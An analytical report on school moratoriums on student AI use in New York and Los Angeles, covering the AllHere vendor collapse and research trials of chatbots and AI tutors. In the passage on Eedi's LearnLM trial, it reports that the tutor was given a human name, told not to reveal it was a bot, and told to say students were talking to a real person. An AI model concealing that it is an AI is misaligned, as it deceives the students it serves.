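The concern about relationships also applies to software other than generative AI. A child who works alone with an ordinary reading program is just as cut off from classmates, but New York's ban doesn't cover that program. New York's screen-time rule does, but it is only a recommendation from third grade up. The concern is therefore a reason to limit screens in general, except where it applies to companion chatbots, which the American Federation of Teachers wants schools to ban for students under 16.

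### Young children and the stove

Mamdani explained the age limit by comparing AI to cooking. He said a six-year-old is too young to slice an onion, fry an egg or use a stove safely, but is mature enough to learn at 16. His argument depends on the empirical premise that AI endangers young children in ways older students can learn to manage, and the value premise that adults should withhold a dangerous tool until a child can handle it.

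The comparison between chatbots and stoves is weaker than it sounds. A burn is immediate and obvious, so parents have a good idea of when a child is ready to cook. If a chatbot weakens a child's writing, the damage builds up slowly and people may not notice it for years, which makes the right age much harder to find. Most children also start cooking well before 16, by stirring a pot with an adult beside them, so the comparison could equally support supervised chatbot use in fifth grade.

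It also doesn't explain why the line falls between eighth and ninth grade. The American Federation of Teachers would ban all student-facing AI in elementary school, including digital tutors, and let secondary students use it only under a teacher's supervision. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher and member of the AI Moratorium Coalition, told Mills Rodrigo that the next policy should go further than New York's in restricting high school students because they are "extremely vulnerable". She worries that teenagers in distress will turn to chatbots as free therapy. New York already blocks general and companion chatbots at school in every grade, so most of that risk now lies outside school.

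Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution in Educational Spaces objects to the high school rules, telling Klein that the pilots would make students "guinea pigs for big tech" before the city had any framework for judging the programs. The district's software review doesn't yet test whether students learn from a program.

### Student data, profit and the collapse of AllHere

Mamdani said families deserve to know that "their children's data won't be mined by big tech" and that no company's bottom line will compromise their children's growth. The parent campaign makes the case in more detail. Haimson, in *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, asserts that most AI programs collect personal information for commercial purposes, in violation of New York's student privacy law. Her petition singles out Amira, the reading program, because it records children's voices and parents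 can't find out how the company uses the recordings. In outline:

1. AI vendors collect sensitive data about students, and they are in business to make money. (Empirical)
2. Some will neglect students' interests when money is at stake, and districts often won't find out in time. (Empirical)
3. Schools shouldn't expose children to that risk for an unproven benefit. (Value)
4. So schools should keep these products out, at least until they can check them properly.

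The case that best fits this argument is Ed, an AI chatbot platform that the Los Angeles school district launched in March 2024. Superintendent Alberto Carvalho promised it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", according to Education Week (2024). Ed was meant to answer questions from students and families about grades and upcoming tests in many languages. To do that, it needed records of students' attendance, grades and special education services.

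The district had hired a startup called AllHere to build Ed for up to $6 million over five years. Until then, AllHere had mainly sold a system that texted parents to improve attendance. In June 2024, three months after Ed's launch, the company announced it had furloughed most of its employees, and its founder and chief executive, Joanna Smith-Griffin, left. The district took Ed offline because no AllHere staff remained to supervise it. By then the district had paid about $3 million, according to LA School Report.

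*Whistleblower* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineering director, had meanwhile been warning officials about how the chatbot, Ed, handled data. Whiteley said Ed attached students' personal information to every prompt, even when the question didn't require it, and needlessly shared those prompts with other companies. He also said it sent seven out of eight requests to servers abroad. In the source code he provided, a user who typed only "Hello" got back the student's grades and progress toward graduation. Whiteley said none of the agencies he wrote to had replied.

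The district responded that its contract barred AllHere from storing student data outside the United States without permission. It also said it had closely reviewed the platform's compliance with privacy law, according to EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024). Carvalho said AllHere had denied the allegations. The district's inspector general opened an inquiry, and investigators interviewed Whiteley on 2 July. LAist reported that the teachers' union, United Teachers Los Angeles, urged the district to bring in outside lawyers and investigate.

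In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Smith-Griffin with defrauding AllHere's investors of nearly $10 million. They allege that she told investors the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about $11,000, and that she named New York City's schools as a customer when AllHere had no contract with them. *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, notes that these are accusations and that she is presumed innocent. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*.

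In February 2026 the FBI searched Superintendent Carvalho's home and the district's headquarters, and the school board put him on paid leave. The investigation appeared to concern the AllHere contract, according to the Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026), although the authorities had given no details. Carvalho, who denied any wrongdoing, resigned in June. Prosecutors had not charged him with a crime when *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reviewed the case that month. Less than three months later, the district blocked generative AI for all its students.

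The AllHere case is good evidence that a large district can misjudge a vendor. Los Angeles had privacy rules and an inspector general but still signed a contract with a company that collapsed within months of the launch. The case is weaker evidence about student data, because Whiteley's account remains an allegation and the criminal charges concern investors.

Critics of bans can reply that AllHere was a purchasing failure. The experts whom Peetz Stephens and colleagues consulted advised districts to buy tools for narrowly defined problems, distrust companies that claim their AI can do everything, and test products with a small group first. A district can follow this advice without banning AI. Los Angeles has also had problems with technology that didn't involve AI. Its 2013 plan to give every student an iPad led to an FBI investigation too, which ended without charges. In June 2024, a hacker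 offered to sell Los Angeles student data that another vendor had stored with a cloud company, and the district said its investigation had found no connection to AllHere.

Generative AI raises one privacy problem that practice software mostly doesn't. Students can type anything into a chatbot, including details about their health or family, and the vendor often passes the text to a second company that runs the language model. Strict contracts can deal with some of this. New York requires every vendor to sign a privacy agreement and explain what data it collects, and it forbids schools from accepting free software that would normally cost money. A pause helps if the district uses the time to write and enforce rules like these, but a permanent ban on student use would still leave student records with dozens of other vendors.

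Publishers sell printed textbooks for profit too, so what matters is whether a company will make its product safer when doing so costs it money. The American Federation of Teachers set up a five-year, $23 million training academy with AI companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, told Sparks that the companies had kept their promise not to influence what the academy teaches, but had been slower to accept the union's standards for safety and privacy, which would require them to change their products.

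### Preparing students for work

Opponents of bans argue that students will need AI in their jobs and that schools should teach them to use it well. Jean-Claude Brizard runs Digital Promise, a nonprofit that works on technology and equity, and once led Chicago's schools. He called New York's rule a "knee-jerk reaction" and said teachers could use AI thoughtfully to help students think critically and be creative. He also objected that children from richer families would learn to use AI anyway. The argument needs three premises:

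1. Most students will use AI at work. (Empirical)
2. They will use it much better if they practice at school. (Empirical)
3. Preparing students for work is part of a school's job. (Value)

The strongest reply is that lessons about today's chatbots will probably be out of date by the time young students graduate. A second grader in 2026 will finish high school in 2037, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Knowing enough history or math to spot a wrong answer will still be useful then. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a history teacher in New York, thinks students who let AI do their critical thinking will never learn to do it themselves, which she said will leave them unprepared for a world in which AI replaces "any job that's a template". But she also wants schools to teach students how to use AI, because many of her students worry about it and use it anyway.

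The same reply hardly works for a student in the last year of high school, because a one-year moratorium takes away their only remaining chance to practice using AI with a teacher before college or a job. Los Angeles board member Nick Melvoin has doubts about banning AI for older teenagers, even though he led the board's April resolution to cut screen time. The moratorium ended approved AI use by students aged 13 and over, which is the kind of guided practice Brizard wants.

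New York's two lessons on AI can teach high school students that chatbots make things up, but most of those students get no practice spotting made-up answers.

### Use moves home

A school district can block AI on its own devices, but students still have phones. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that students will use ChatGPT or Claude on personal accounts, and that teaching them when not to use AI may therefore matter more than restricting it. This argument depends on the empirical premises that a ban shifts AI use from school to home and that students use AI worse at home, where the chatbot will give them the answer and no teacher is watching. It also depends on the value premise that a school remains partly responsible for what students do there.

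At New York's announcement, a reporter said that students already used AI at home to cheat. Samuels replied that the district would help teachers deal with outside use and keep talking to parents, as it had after the cellphone ban. When another reporter asked about punishment for students who broke the rule, Mamdani named none and said he trusted principals, superintendents and teachers to carry out the rule.

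This argument is weakest in its claim that a ban shifts use. A student who already used a chatbot for homework every evening didn't get the habit from a school ban, and might keep it if the school allowed chatbots. A ban may even help teachers respond by moving essays and problem sets into class, where they can see what students write without assistance. But teachers lose the chance to go through a chatbot's answer with a student and point out what's wrong with it.

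### Losing the tutor along with the chatbot

Critics also object that a blanket ban removes AI tutors that guide students along with chatbots that give them answers. Richard Culatta, who heads the education technology association ISTE+ASCD, made the same objection to Los Angeles's screen-time limits in April. "Not all screen time is equal," he said, urging the district to judge the quality of technology use instead of counting minutes. Applied to AI, his position combines an empirical claim, that some tools help students learn, with a value judgment, that schools should not withhold those tools because similar ones do harm.

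AI tutoring products are hard to tell apart. A vendor can call almost any program a tutor, and the label doesn't show how soon the program will give the answer to a student who keeps asking. Until New York tests whether these products teach well, it can't reliably admit only the good ones to its lower grades. A blanket rule is therefore reasonable, but some students will miss out on a tutor that would have helped them, and only trials of good tutors can show how much those students lose.

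### Who should decide, and why staff keep the tools

New York's abandoned March draft left most decisions about student use to teachers. Its defenders could make the empirical claim that teachers know their own students best, and the value claim that schools should respect professional judgment. But a teacher can't check where a product sends student data or run a trial to see whether it works. And if every teacher decides separately, a student could face different rules in each class.

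Not all teachers want that freedom. Some of the leading campaigners for the ban, including Meijer and Kyle DeAngelis, teach in New York elementary schools, and these two belong to the same caucus of the city's teachers' union. National and local unions have mostly sought a collective say. Weingarten expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" this year, and the union in St. Paul, Minnesota, has put language on AI into its labor contract. After Ed failed, United Teachers Los Angeles insisted that any future AI tools were subject to collective bargaining. In May, Weingarten said, "I am not calling for a ban on AI", but she later backed New York's moratorium on the day the city announced it.

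Parents also claim a right to decide. Keri Rodrigues, president of the National Parents Union, called New York's rule "a political mess" because officials had promised parents a voice and then presented them with a finished policy. Other parents had signed petitions demanding this policy, so her complaint is about how the city chose among parents' demands.

The title of Stanford SCALE's commentary on the bans, *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, points to another objection, that it seems inconsistent to let staff use AI if it is too risky for students. The different treatment makes sense for learning, because a teacher who has planned hundreds of lessons loses little by asking a chatbot to draft another, whereas a student who has never planned an essay still needs to learn how. It makes much less sense for privacy, because a teacher who pastes a student's essay into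 a chatbot exposes the same data as the student would. New York reduces this problem by requiring privacy approval for the tools staff use. People who support a ban mainly because of concerns about data or profit should also want tighter rules for staff, as the AI Moratorium Coalition does.

### The burden of proof and the cost of waiting

Many supporters of the bans don't claim to know that AI harms children. They argue that schools shouldn't have to find out by trying it on them. Weingarten called the technology that schools have already adopted "a huge experiment on kids". Mamdani said that he had yet to see a study, apart from industry-funded ones, in which AI benefited elementary or middle school students. The City Council members whose letter Class Size Matters published in June wanted a pause until the city had developed "rigorous guardrails" with public and expert input. This is a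 precautionary argument:

1. Nobody has shown that student-facing AI helps young children learn. (Empirical)
2. It might do them serious or lasting harm. (Empirical)
3. Those who want to bring a possibly harmful product into schools should have to show that it is safe and useful. (Value)
4. Waiting costs little, and a district can reverse its decision later. (Empirical)
5. So schools should wait.

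Campaigners for a ban compare AI with cellphones. Haimson's petition describes New York's school phone ban as an overwhelming success that came "ten years too late". State Senator Jabari Brisport, a former math teacher, said legislators had more than a decade of research on smartphones and social media before they passed that ban, and he was glad the city would not wait so long over AI. The comparison shows why delay can be dangerous when a product turns out to be harmful, but it doesn't show that AI is harmful.

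Waiting does little harm if students lose little during the year and can make it up afterward. Both are plausible for a typical second grader, who has ten more years of school. They are less plausible for a high school senior, or for a third grader who is behind in reading and would have caught up with the help of an effective program. The claim that waiting does little harm therefore assumes part of what the two sides are arguing about, which is whether the tools help.

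A simple calculation makes this clearer. Suppose a district believes that a tool will either raise scores by 0.15 SD or lower them by 0.05 SD, and let *p* be the probability that it helps. The expected effect of a year's use is

0.15*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.20*p* − 0.05,

which is negative only if *p* is below 0.25. With these invented figures, a district that cares only about average scores should ban the tool only if it thinks the chance of a benefit is less than one in four. If the possible gain is 0.05 SD and the possible loss 0.15 SD, the threshold rises to 0.75, and the district should demand strong evidence before letting students use the tool. Placing the burden of proof on the product is thus sensible when the possible harm is larger than the possible benefit, or harder to undo.

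If the possible benefit is larger, opponents of a ban can reverse the precautionary argument. They can say that withholding a good tutor might do lasting harm to students who are falling behind, so supporters of a ban should have to prove that withholding it is safe. One reply is that a school is more to blame for harm it causes than for help it fails to give. Many people believe that, especially where children are concerned, but it is a value judgment that no trial could confirm. The precautionary argument also has to be applied consistently. If schools must keep out unproven products, they should also remove a lot of software that doesn't use generative AI.

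A ban with an end date may also be harder to reverse than it seems. New York soon dropped its first ban, but parents had no organized movement to defend it then. Mills Rodrigo expects organized opposition to almost any attempt to relax the new rules.

Mamdani said he chose one year over the two that campaigners wanted so that the city could evaluate the results and then extend or amend the policy. A year is long enough to list the AI products in schools, write contracts and set standards for approving software, which is much of what the petition asked for. It is less suited to showing whether AI helps students in eighth grade and below, because hardly any of them will be using it at school. Officials could compare this year's test scores with last year's, but new screen-time limits took effect in the same grades at the same time, so no one could separate the two effects.

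The high school pilots could provide more evidence. So far the district has promised only a "limited evaluation plan", and its advisory coalition will report in April 2027, before the school year ends. Schools volunteer for the pilots, so those that take part may differ from the rest in ways that affect their results. If more schools apply than the cap of 50,000 students allows, the city could address this problem at little expense by choosing among them by lottery instead of reviewing applications case by case. It could then give the same unassisted test to students in the schools that won the lottery and those that lost.

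## Experiments with chatbots that give answers

In the fall of 2023, researchers gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with math practice, then tested them without any help. Students who had practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17 percent lower than students who had practiced without AI (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). This result is the most direct experimental support for the claim that students skip the work of learning when a chatbot will do it for them.

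### Math practice in a Turkish high school

About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the semester's math. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic at the board. Students then worked on practice problems and took an exam with books and laptops closed. Teachers paired each exam problem with a very similar practice problem, and the practice and exam scores both counted toward students' grades.

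Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their textbooks and notes but no devices. Others had a plain chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, preloaded with the current problem and instructed to help the student solve it. The remaining classes used the same model with extra material from their teachers: the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes students usually make, and advice on giving feedback. This hint version was also instructed not to give the answer away. Because the school places students in its regular classes at random, assigning whole classes to the three conditions produced a randomized trial. The researchers left the honors classes out of their main analysis because the school doesn't fill those at random.

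The table shows average scores out of 100. The score for each of the two chatbots is the average of the classes without AI plus the chatbot's estimated effect, adjusted for students' earlier grades.

| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the hint version raised them by 127 percent, but neither group did better on the exam. The 17 percent fall in exam scores is only 5.4 points out of 100, because scores were low to begin with. That is about 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a median student down to roughly the 42nd percentile. Given the margin of error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points.

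Students who used the hint version scored almost exactly as well on the exam as students who had no AI. The hints removed the harm, but they produced no measurable gain in learning, even though they more than doubled practice scores. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.08 SD.

Students misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought they had done significantly better on the exam. The rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's memory experiment were similarly overconfident. Both chatbots narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but the gap returned on the exam, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would also be misled into thinking that struggling students were catching up.

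### Why practice improved while learning fell

Students who copy a solution to a counting problem get the marks without deciding which method applies, but they have to make that decision themselves in the exam an hour later.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 taught students wrong methods. In the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers checked this by sending the plain chatbot students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It answered correctly only 51 percent of the time, and most of its mistakes were errors of reasoning, not arithmetic.

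Bastani and colleagues then compared results problem by problem. On practice problems that the chatbot always solved, its users scored about 36 points higher than students without AI. On those where it always reasoned wrongly, the estimates imply that its users scored about 9 points lower. This is the pattern to expect if many students handed in whatever the chatbot wrote. But the chatbot's reasoning errors made no detectable difference on the matching exam problems, so absorbing bad methods probably wasn't why students lost marks there. The chat logs also suggest that students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, whereas they asked the hint version for help or tried out their own answers on it.

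Copying is thus the best-supported explanation, though the experiment doesn't fully isolate it. The hint version differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, since it withheld answers and also had the correct solutions. And on problems that the plain chatbot always got right, its users scored an estimated 3.5 points lower on the exam than students without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

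### Reading with a chatbot or with notes

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, reports an experiment on understanding history passages, which is harder to hand over to a chatbot than a math problem with one answer to copy. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model that runs a chatbot.) Between March and July 2024, 405 students aged 14 and 15 at seven English secondary schools studied two passages of under 400 words, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban missile crisis. Every student studied one passage with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5. For the other passage, about half of them took notes and the rest took notes while also using the chatbot. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each passage, and nobody told them to expect a test.

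Students took the test three days later, without notes or AI, and the researchers analyzed the results of 344 of them. Those who had taken notes on one passage and used the chatbot on another averaged 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions about the passage with notes and 8.8 on the one with the chatbot. On inference questions, they averaged 4.9 out of 12 with notes and 4.0 with the chatbot.

Combining notes with the chatbot helped much less. Students who did both scored 9.7 on factual questions, compared with 9.0 for those who used only the chatbot, and were no better at writing down what they remembered without prompting. They may have divided their attention, or relied on the chatbot's wording instead of their own.

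As in Turkey, students' impressions didn't match their scores. Of those who tried both notes and the chatbot, 42 percent preferred the chatbot and 27 percent preferred notes. On average, they also rated the chatbot more helpful for understanding and learning the text.

Kreijkes and colleagues did not include a group that only read the passages, so their experiment doesn't show that the chatbot harmed anyone's learning. Using the chatbot may have helped students more than reading alone but less than taking notes. The comparison with notes is still the one that matters for a school, because notes cost nothing and students already know how to take them. The sample was also unusual, since four of the seven schools were selective or fee-paying and only 19 of the 344 students received free school meals.

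### When a chatbot does no harm, or helps

AI can raise students' practice scores without reducing how much they learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, summarize 14 randomized trials that tested students without AI. One of these, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, has the youngest participants of any experiment discussed here. The researchers gave 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 ten sessions of Python programming, with or without Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code. Codex raised performance during training by 1.67 SD, a very large effect. On a test without Codex straight afterward, the two groups did about the same, with 61.3 percent for learners who had used it and 62.9 percent for the others. A week later the Codex group was somewhat better at modifying existing code, though with so few learners this could be chance.

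Bassner and colleagues found a similar pattern among 275 university students learning Java in Munich. Both unrestricted ChatGPT and a guided tutor raised scores on a 90-minute exercise, but neither had a detectable effect on scores in a supervised knowledge test.

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, in which the chatbot helped. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Only some could use ChatGPT. On a test without AI immediately afterward, students who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). Cheating may account for part of this, because students in the ChatGPT group broke the test's rules more often. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, their lead was 3.9 points (0.21 SD), just short of the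 usual threshold for statistical significance.

How the students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Among those who used it, 61 percent used it mainly to explain ideas or comment on their own writing, and 9 percent had it do the work. Graders rated the essays of the students who delegated the work 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when everyone wrote alone, that advantage was gone. However, these percentages imply that fewer than ten students delegated the work, and because students chose how to use ChatGPT, those who delegated may have cared less about the topic.

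Experiments that assign students to different ways of using the same AI avoid that problem. Contractor and Reyes found six. In four, students whom researchers had steered toward doing more of the thinking themselves scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. The four with higher scores include the Turkish experiment and the English one, in which researchers steered students by asking them to take notes.

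One likely reason ordinary ChatGPT helped at Middlebury, while a very similar chatbot did harm in Turkey, is that the tests differed. The Turkish exam required students to solve new problems, a skill that takes practice, while the Middlebury tests mostly required them to recall and explain ideas, which they could learn from a good explanation. ChatGPT users at Middlebury also put the effort they saved back into the topic, spending a smaller share of their 35 minutes writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. They were students at a selective college, working in a supervised lab for rewards that depended on how well they did, so they had more reason to read further than a ninth grader hurrying to finish homework.

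### Essays and brain recordings

Essays are one of parents' and teachers' main worries, but there is little evidence on children's writing. None of the school-age trials in Contractor and Reyes' summary focused on essays. *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning* describes a small randomized trial from December 2023 in which 50 undergraduates practiced essay writing with or without a chatbot, then wrote an essay without one 14 days later. The chatbot group averaged 6.50 points and the others 6.23. With so few students, the true effect could be anything from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 1.1, so the trial is weak evidence for either side.

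The much-cited MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 54 adults as they wrote short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote from essays they had just written. Weaker connectivity would be expected when software does part of the writing, and it isn't a sign of damage. The comparison most relevant to schools came when people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it in a final session, but only 18 participants took part in that session. The study included no children and didn't test whether anyone had learned school material, so it can't show that AI slows a child's development.

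### Homework over months and years

Most of the students in these experiments used a chatbot for no more than a few hours, whereas students do homework for years, usually without a teacher present.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment in a course on mathematical proofs. Students assigned earlier access to two AI tools earned higher homework scores, but their scores on the next exam, taken without AI, did not differ significantly from their classmates'. Later, when students could choose how much to use the tools, heavier chatbot users got lower exam scores. But students with less confidence in their own ability also used the chatbot more, so the lower scores can't be attributed entirely to chatbot use.

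The same difficulty affects *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), a far larger study that analyzed up to 30 months of records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. Nobody assigned these students to use AI. The researchers asked them when they had started, then compared the change in their scores with the change among students who never started. After about six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18 percent and the time per assignment had dropped from 64 to 45 minutes, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. Among students who had used AI for two years or more, scores were 24 percent lower on the high school entrance exam and 18 percent lower on the college entrance exam.

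About four in five AI users finished their homework faster than the quickest non-users, which suggests that they were having AI do the work. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses. This fits the Turkish finding about copying. The pattern also extends well beyond math. The researcher Rismanchian, discussing a working paper on math students with FutureEd's *From the Field*, worried that "cognitive surrender" might be happening in "writing, science, everything". In the Chinese county, exam scores fell most in subjects such as politics and geography, by 27 percent on average, compared with 22 percent in science and math and 9 percent in Chinese.

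Strömberg and colleagues make a fairly good case that AI caused at least some of the loss. Before they started using AI, the students who took it up had almost the same scores as those who never did. Falls this large were also very rare among students who hadn't started using AI, even in 2022 and 2023, when hardly anyone had. That makes it less likely that a sudden loss of interest in school led students both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. The main weakness is that students reported for themselves when they had started, sometimes years afterward.

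The size of the effect is harder to believe. The researchers point out that their 20 percent fall is close to the 17 percent in Turkey, but percentages of an average score are a poor basis for comparison because they ignore how widely scores are spread. The fall was 0.19 SD in Turkey and 1.4 SD in China, or about 0.7 SD after adjusting for the narrower spread that comes from averaging several subjects. Even 0.7 SD would take a median student down to the 24th percentile. Months of copied homework might do more than three times as much damage as a single practice session, but some of the difference probably comes from things the researchers couldn't measure.

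AI help with homework does not always have this effect. In two randomized trials, Dai and colleagues added AI hints or feedback to the physics homework of 349 tenth graders in China over five weeks. Students then took the end-of-term exam without AI. The estimated effects on their scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.21 SD, and none was distinguishable from zero.

### Younger children and newer models

A randomized trial can show how one chatbot affected one group of students on one test, usually within a week or two. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes the experimental evidence on AI tutoring as small and short-term. The evidence from experiments with answer-giving chatbots is also small and short-term, and none of these experiments followed children through years of use.

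The experiments also provide very little evidence about the children whom the bans affect most. New York's ban covers ages two to about 14, but apart from the younger members of Kazemitabaar's group of 69, everyone in the experiments described here was a high school student or an adult. The results therefore mostly concern the ages at which New York still permits some AI. It is reasonable to guess that younger children lose more by copying, since they have more basic skills to learn and are less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chinese records give some support to this guess, with larger losses in grades 7 to 9 than in grades 10 to 12, but no experiment has tested it on seven-year-olds.

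The experiments also used older models, GPT-4 for the Turkish students and GPT-3.5 for the English students, and much stronger ones have since replaced both. GPT-4 got about half of the Turkish students' math problems wrong, whereas a current chatbot would rarely get a high school math problem wrong.

More accurate chatbots would probably encourage copying, because students have less reason to check answers that are nearly always right. In the Turkish experiment, students using the plain chatbot outscored students without a chatbot by about 36 points on practice problems that it always solved, compared with 14 points on average. A current model would therefore probably raise practice scores further, while exam scores stayed low. Students who ask for explanations should benefit, though, because the explanations are now more accurate. Stronger models may thus widen the gap between these students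 and those who copy answers.

So far there is little evidence either way. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools results from many studies of college students, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old. In the Chinese county, the loss in exam scores after five months of AI use shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to about 16 percent by June 2025, even as the models improved. Strömberg and colleagues think that students or their teachers were gradually adapting.

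## Trials of AI tutors that guide students or assist human tutors

In the Turkish experiment, students who practiced with the chatbot that gave hints learned about as much as students without AI. Other researchers have tested more elaborate tutors, some for months, and most report gains. How much of a gain is due to the AI depends on what the comparison group did instead.

### How a guided tutor works

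The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, published the full instructions behind one guided tutor. It runs on Eedi, a math platform that hundreds of UK secondary schools use in lessons. One of their sample questions asks for the value of 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* = −2, which is 16. Suppose a student thinks that (−2)² is −4 and arrives at 0. The system then works in four steps:

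1. The platform sets a diagnostic question, which has one right answer and three wrong ones. The question's writers have matched each wrong answer to a common misconception.
2. The student picks 0, and the platform looks up the misconception behind that choice, in this case that the square of a negative number is negative.
3. The platform opens a chat and sends a language model the question, the student's answer, an explanation of the misconception, and the student's year group and predicted score. It instructs the model to ask one short question at a time and not to give the answer. The model might ask what −2 times −2 is.
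4. When the chat ends, the platform shows the original question again. A student who still gets it wrong receives a new question on the same topic.

Only the third step needs generative AI, and the rest works much like older adaptive learning software. Rigorous studies found that well-designed versions of that software helped students learn, though many students didn't want to use them, according to The Hechinger Report. A school under an AI ban could therefore keep most of this system and replace the chat with a prewritten hint.

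Developers also disagree about whether and when a tutor should give the answer. Eedi instructs its model never to give it. Rori, a math tutor used in Ghana, gives a hint first and then a worked solution if the student is still struggling. A Python tutor in Taipei withholds the answer until the student has made a substantial effort. All three count as guided tutors, but a student who wants to avoid thinking can do so most easily with Rori.

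### AI tutoring that human tutors check

In May and June 2025, the LearnLM Team and Eedi spent seven weeks testing LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. They randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint when they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 chatted with a tutor instead, and for each session the platform randomly chose either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM under human supervision. The supervisors, who were qualified teachers, read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

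The table shows the percentage of students who answered correctly after each kind of help.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | Any later question in the unit | First question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4 | 86.8 | 56.2 |
| Human tutor | 91.2 | 94.9 | 60.7 |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0 | 95.4 | 66.2 |

The last column is more informative than results on a question students had just discussed with a tutor, because it shows how they did on a new topic before getting any help with it. Students tutored by the supervised AI did 5.5 percentage points better on this measure than those with human tutors, but with so few students, the true difference could plausibly be between a 1.4-point deficit and a 12.4-point lead. The researchers estimated a 93.6 percent probability that supervised AI was better, but Eedi's press release announced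 that AI tutoring with a human in the loop outperformed human-only support.

If the lead is real, it may come from the AI's repeated questioning. LearnLM kept asking students to explain themselves, whereas human tutors who were short of time tended to stop sooner, according to an episode of the Mr Barton Maths Podcast with Eedi's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot. Several tutors said they had learned new ways of questioning from LearnLM's drafts. The same people also tutored alone, and using these techniques there could have made the gap between the two kinds of session look smaller than it was.

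Supervisors approved 76.4 percent of the 3,617 drafts with no changes or a change of one or two characters, such as deleting an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They most often edited drafts to adjust the pace before persistent questioning exasperated the student (44 percent of edits). About a fifth of edits changed the tone.

At an approval rate of 76.4 percent, an AI tutor working alone would send at least one message that a teacher would have rewritten in many conversations. If a student received eight messages, each with a 76.4 percent chance of needing no real change, the chance that all eight were fine would be 0.764⁸, or about 12 percent. The true figure would be higher if edits cluster in difficult conversations, as they probably do. FutureEd's *Research Notes* concludes from this trial that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", but the trial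 can't support that because no student chatted with LearnLM without human supervision.

Students may also have thought they were talking to a person. The consent process disclosed that tutors might use AI support, but the chat looked the same in both kinds of session. The instructions gave LearnLM a human first name, barred it from revealing that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. A teacher was reading along, so this was partly true. Teenagers may try harder for a person than for software, so a school that openly labels its tutor as AI might get a weaker result.

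The comparison between LearnLM and human tutors is fair on time because both chats took the same place in the lesson. The comparison with prewritten hints is unfair on time because reading a hint takes much less time than finishing a chat. Every chat also involved a qualified teacher. The 10-point gap between supervised AI and hints is therefore a poor estimate of what students would lose if a ban left them with hints alone.

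Eedi's second trial fixes some of these weaknesses. As Eedi's *Launched* describes, it enrolled 1,525 students in years 8 to 10 (roughly ages 12 to 15) at ten UK schools for 12 weeks. Each student stayed in one of four groups throughout:

- practice questions and recorded videos, with no tutor
- an AI tutor that knew the question and the likely misconception
- an AI tutor that also had information about the individual student, such as past performance
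- a human tutor without AI

The main test is STAR Maths, a standardized exam that Eedi didn't write. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published them as of early December.

Even a clear result won't show how the AI performs alone, because human tutors again checked every AI message. The trial could also miss a small difference between the two AI versions. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registered the plan with 1,200 students and calculated only a 59 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, so the trial could easily miss a benefit of that size from giving the AI more information about the student.

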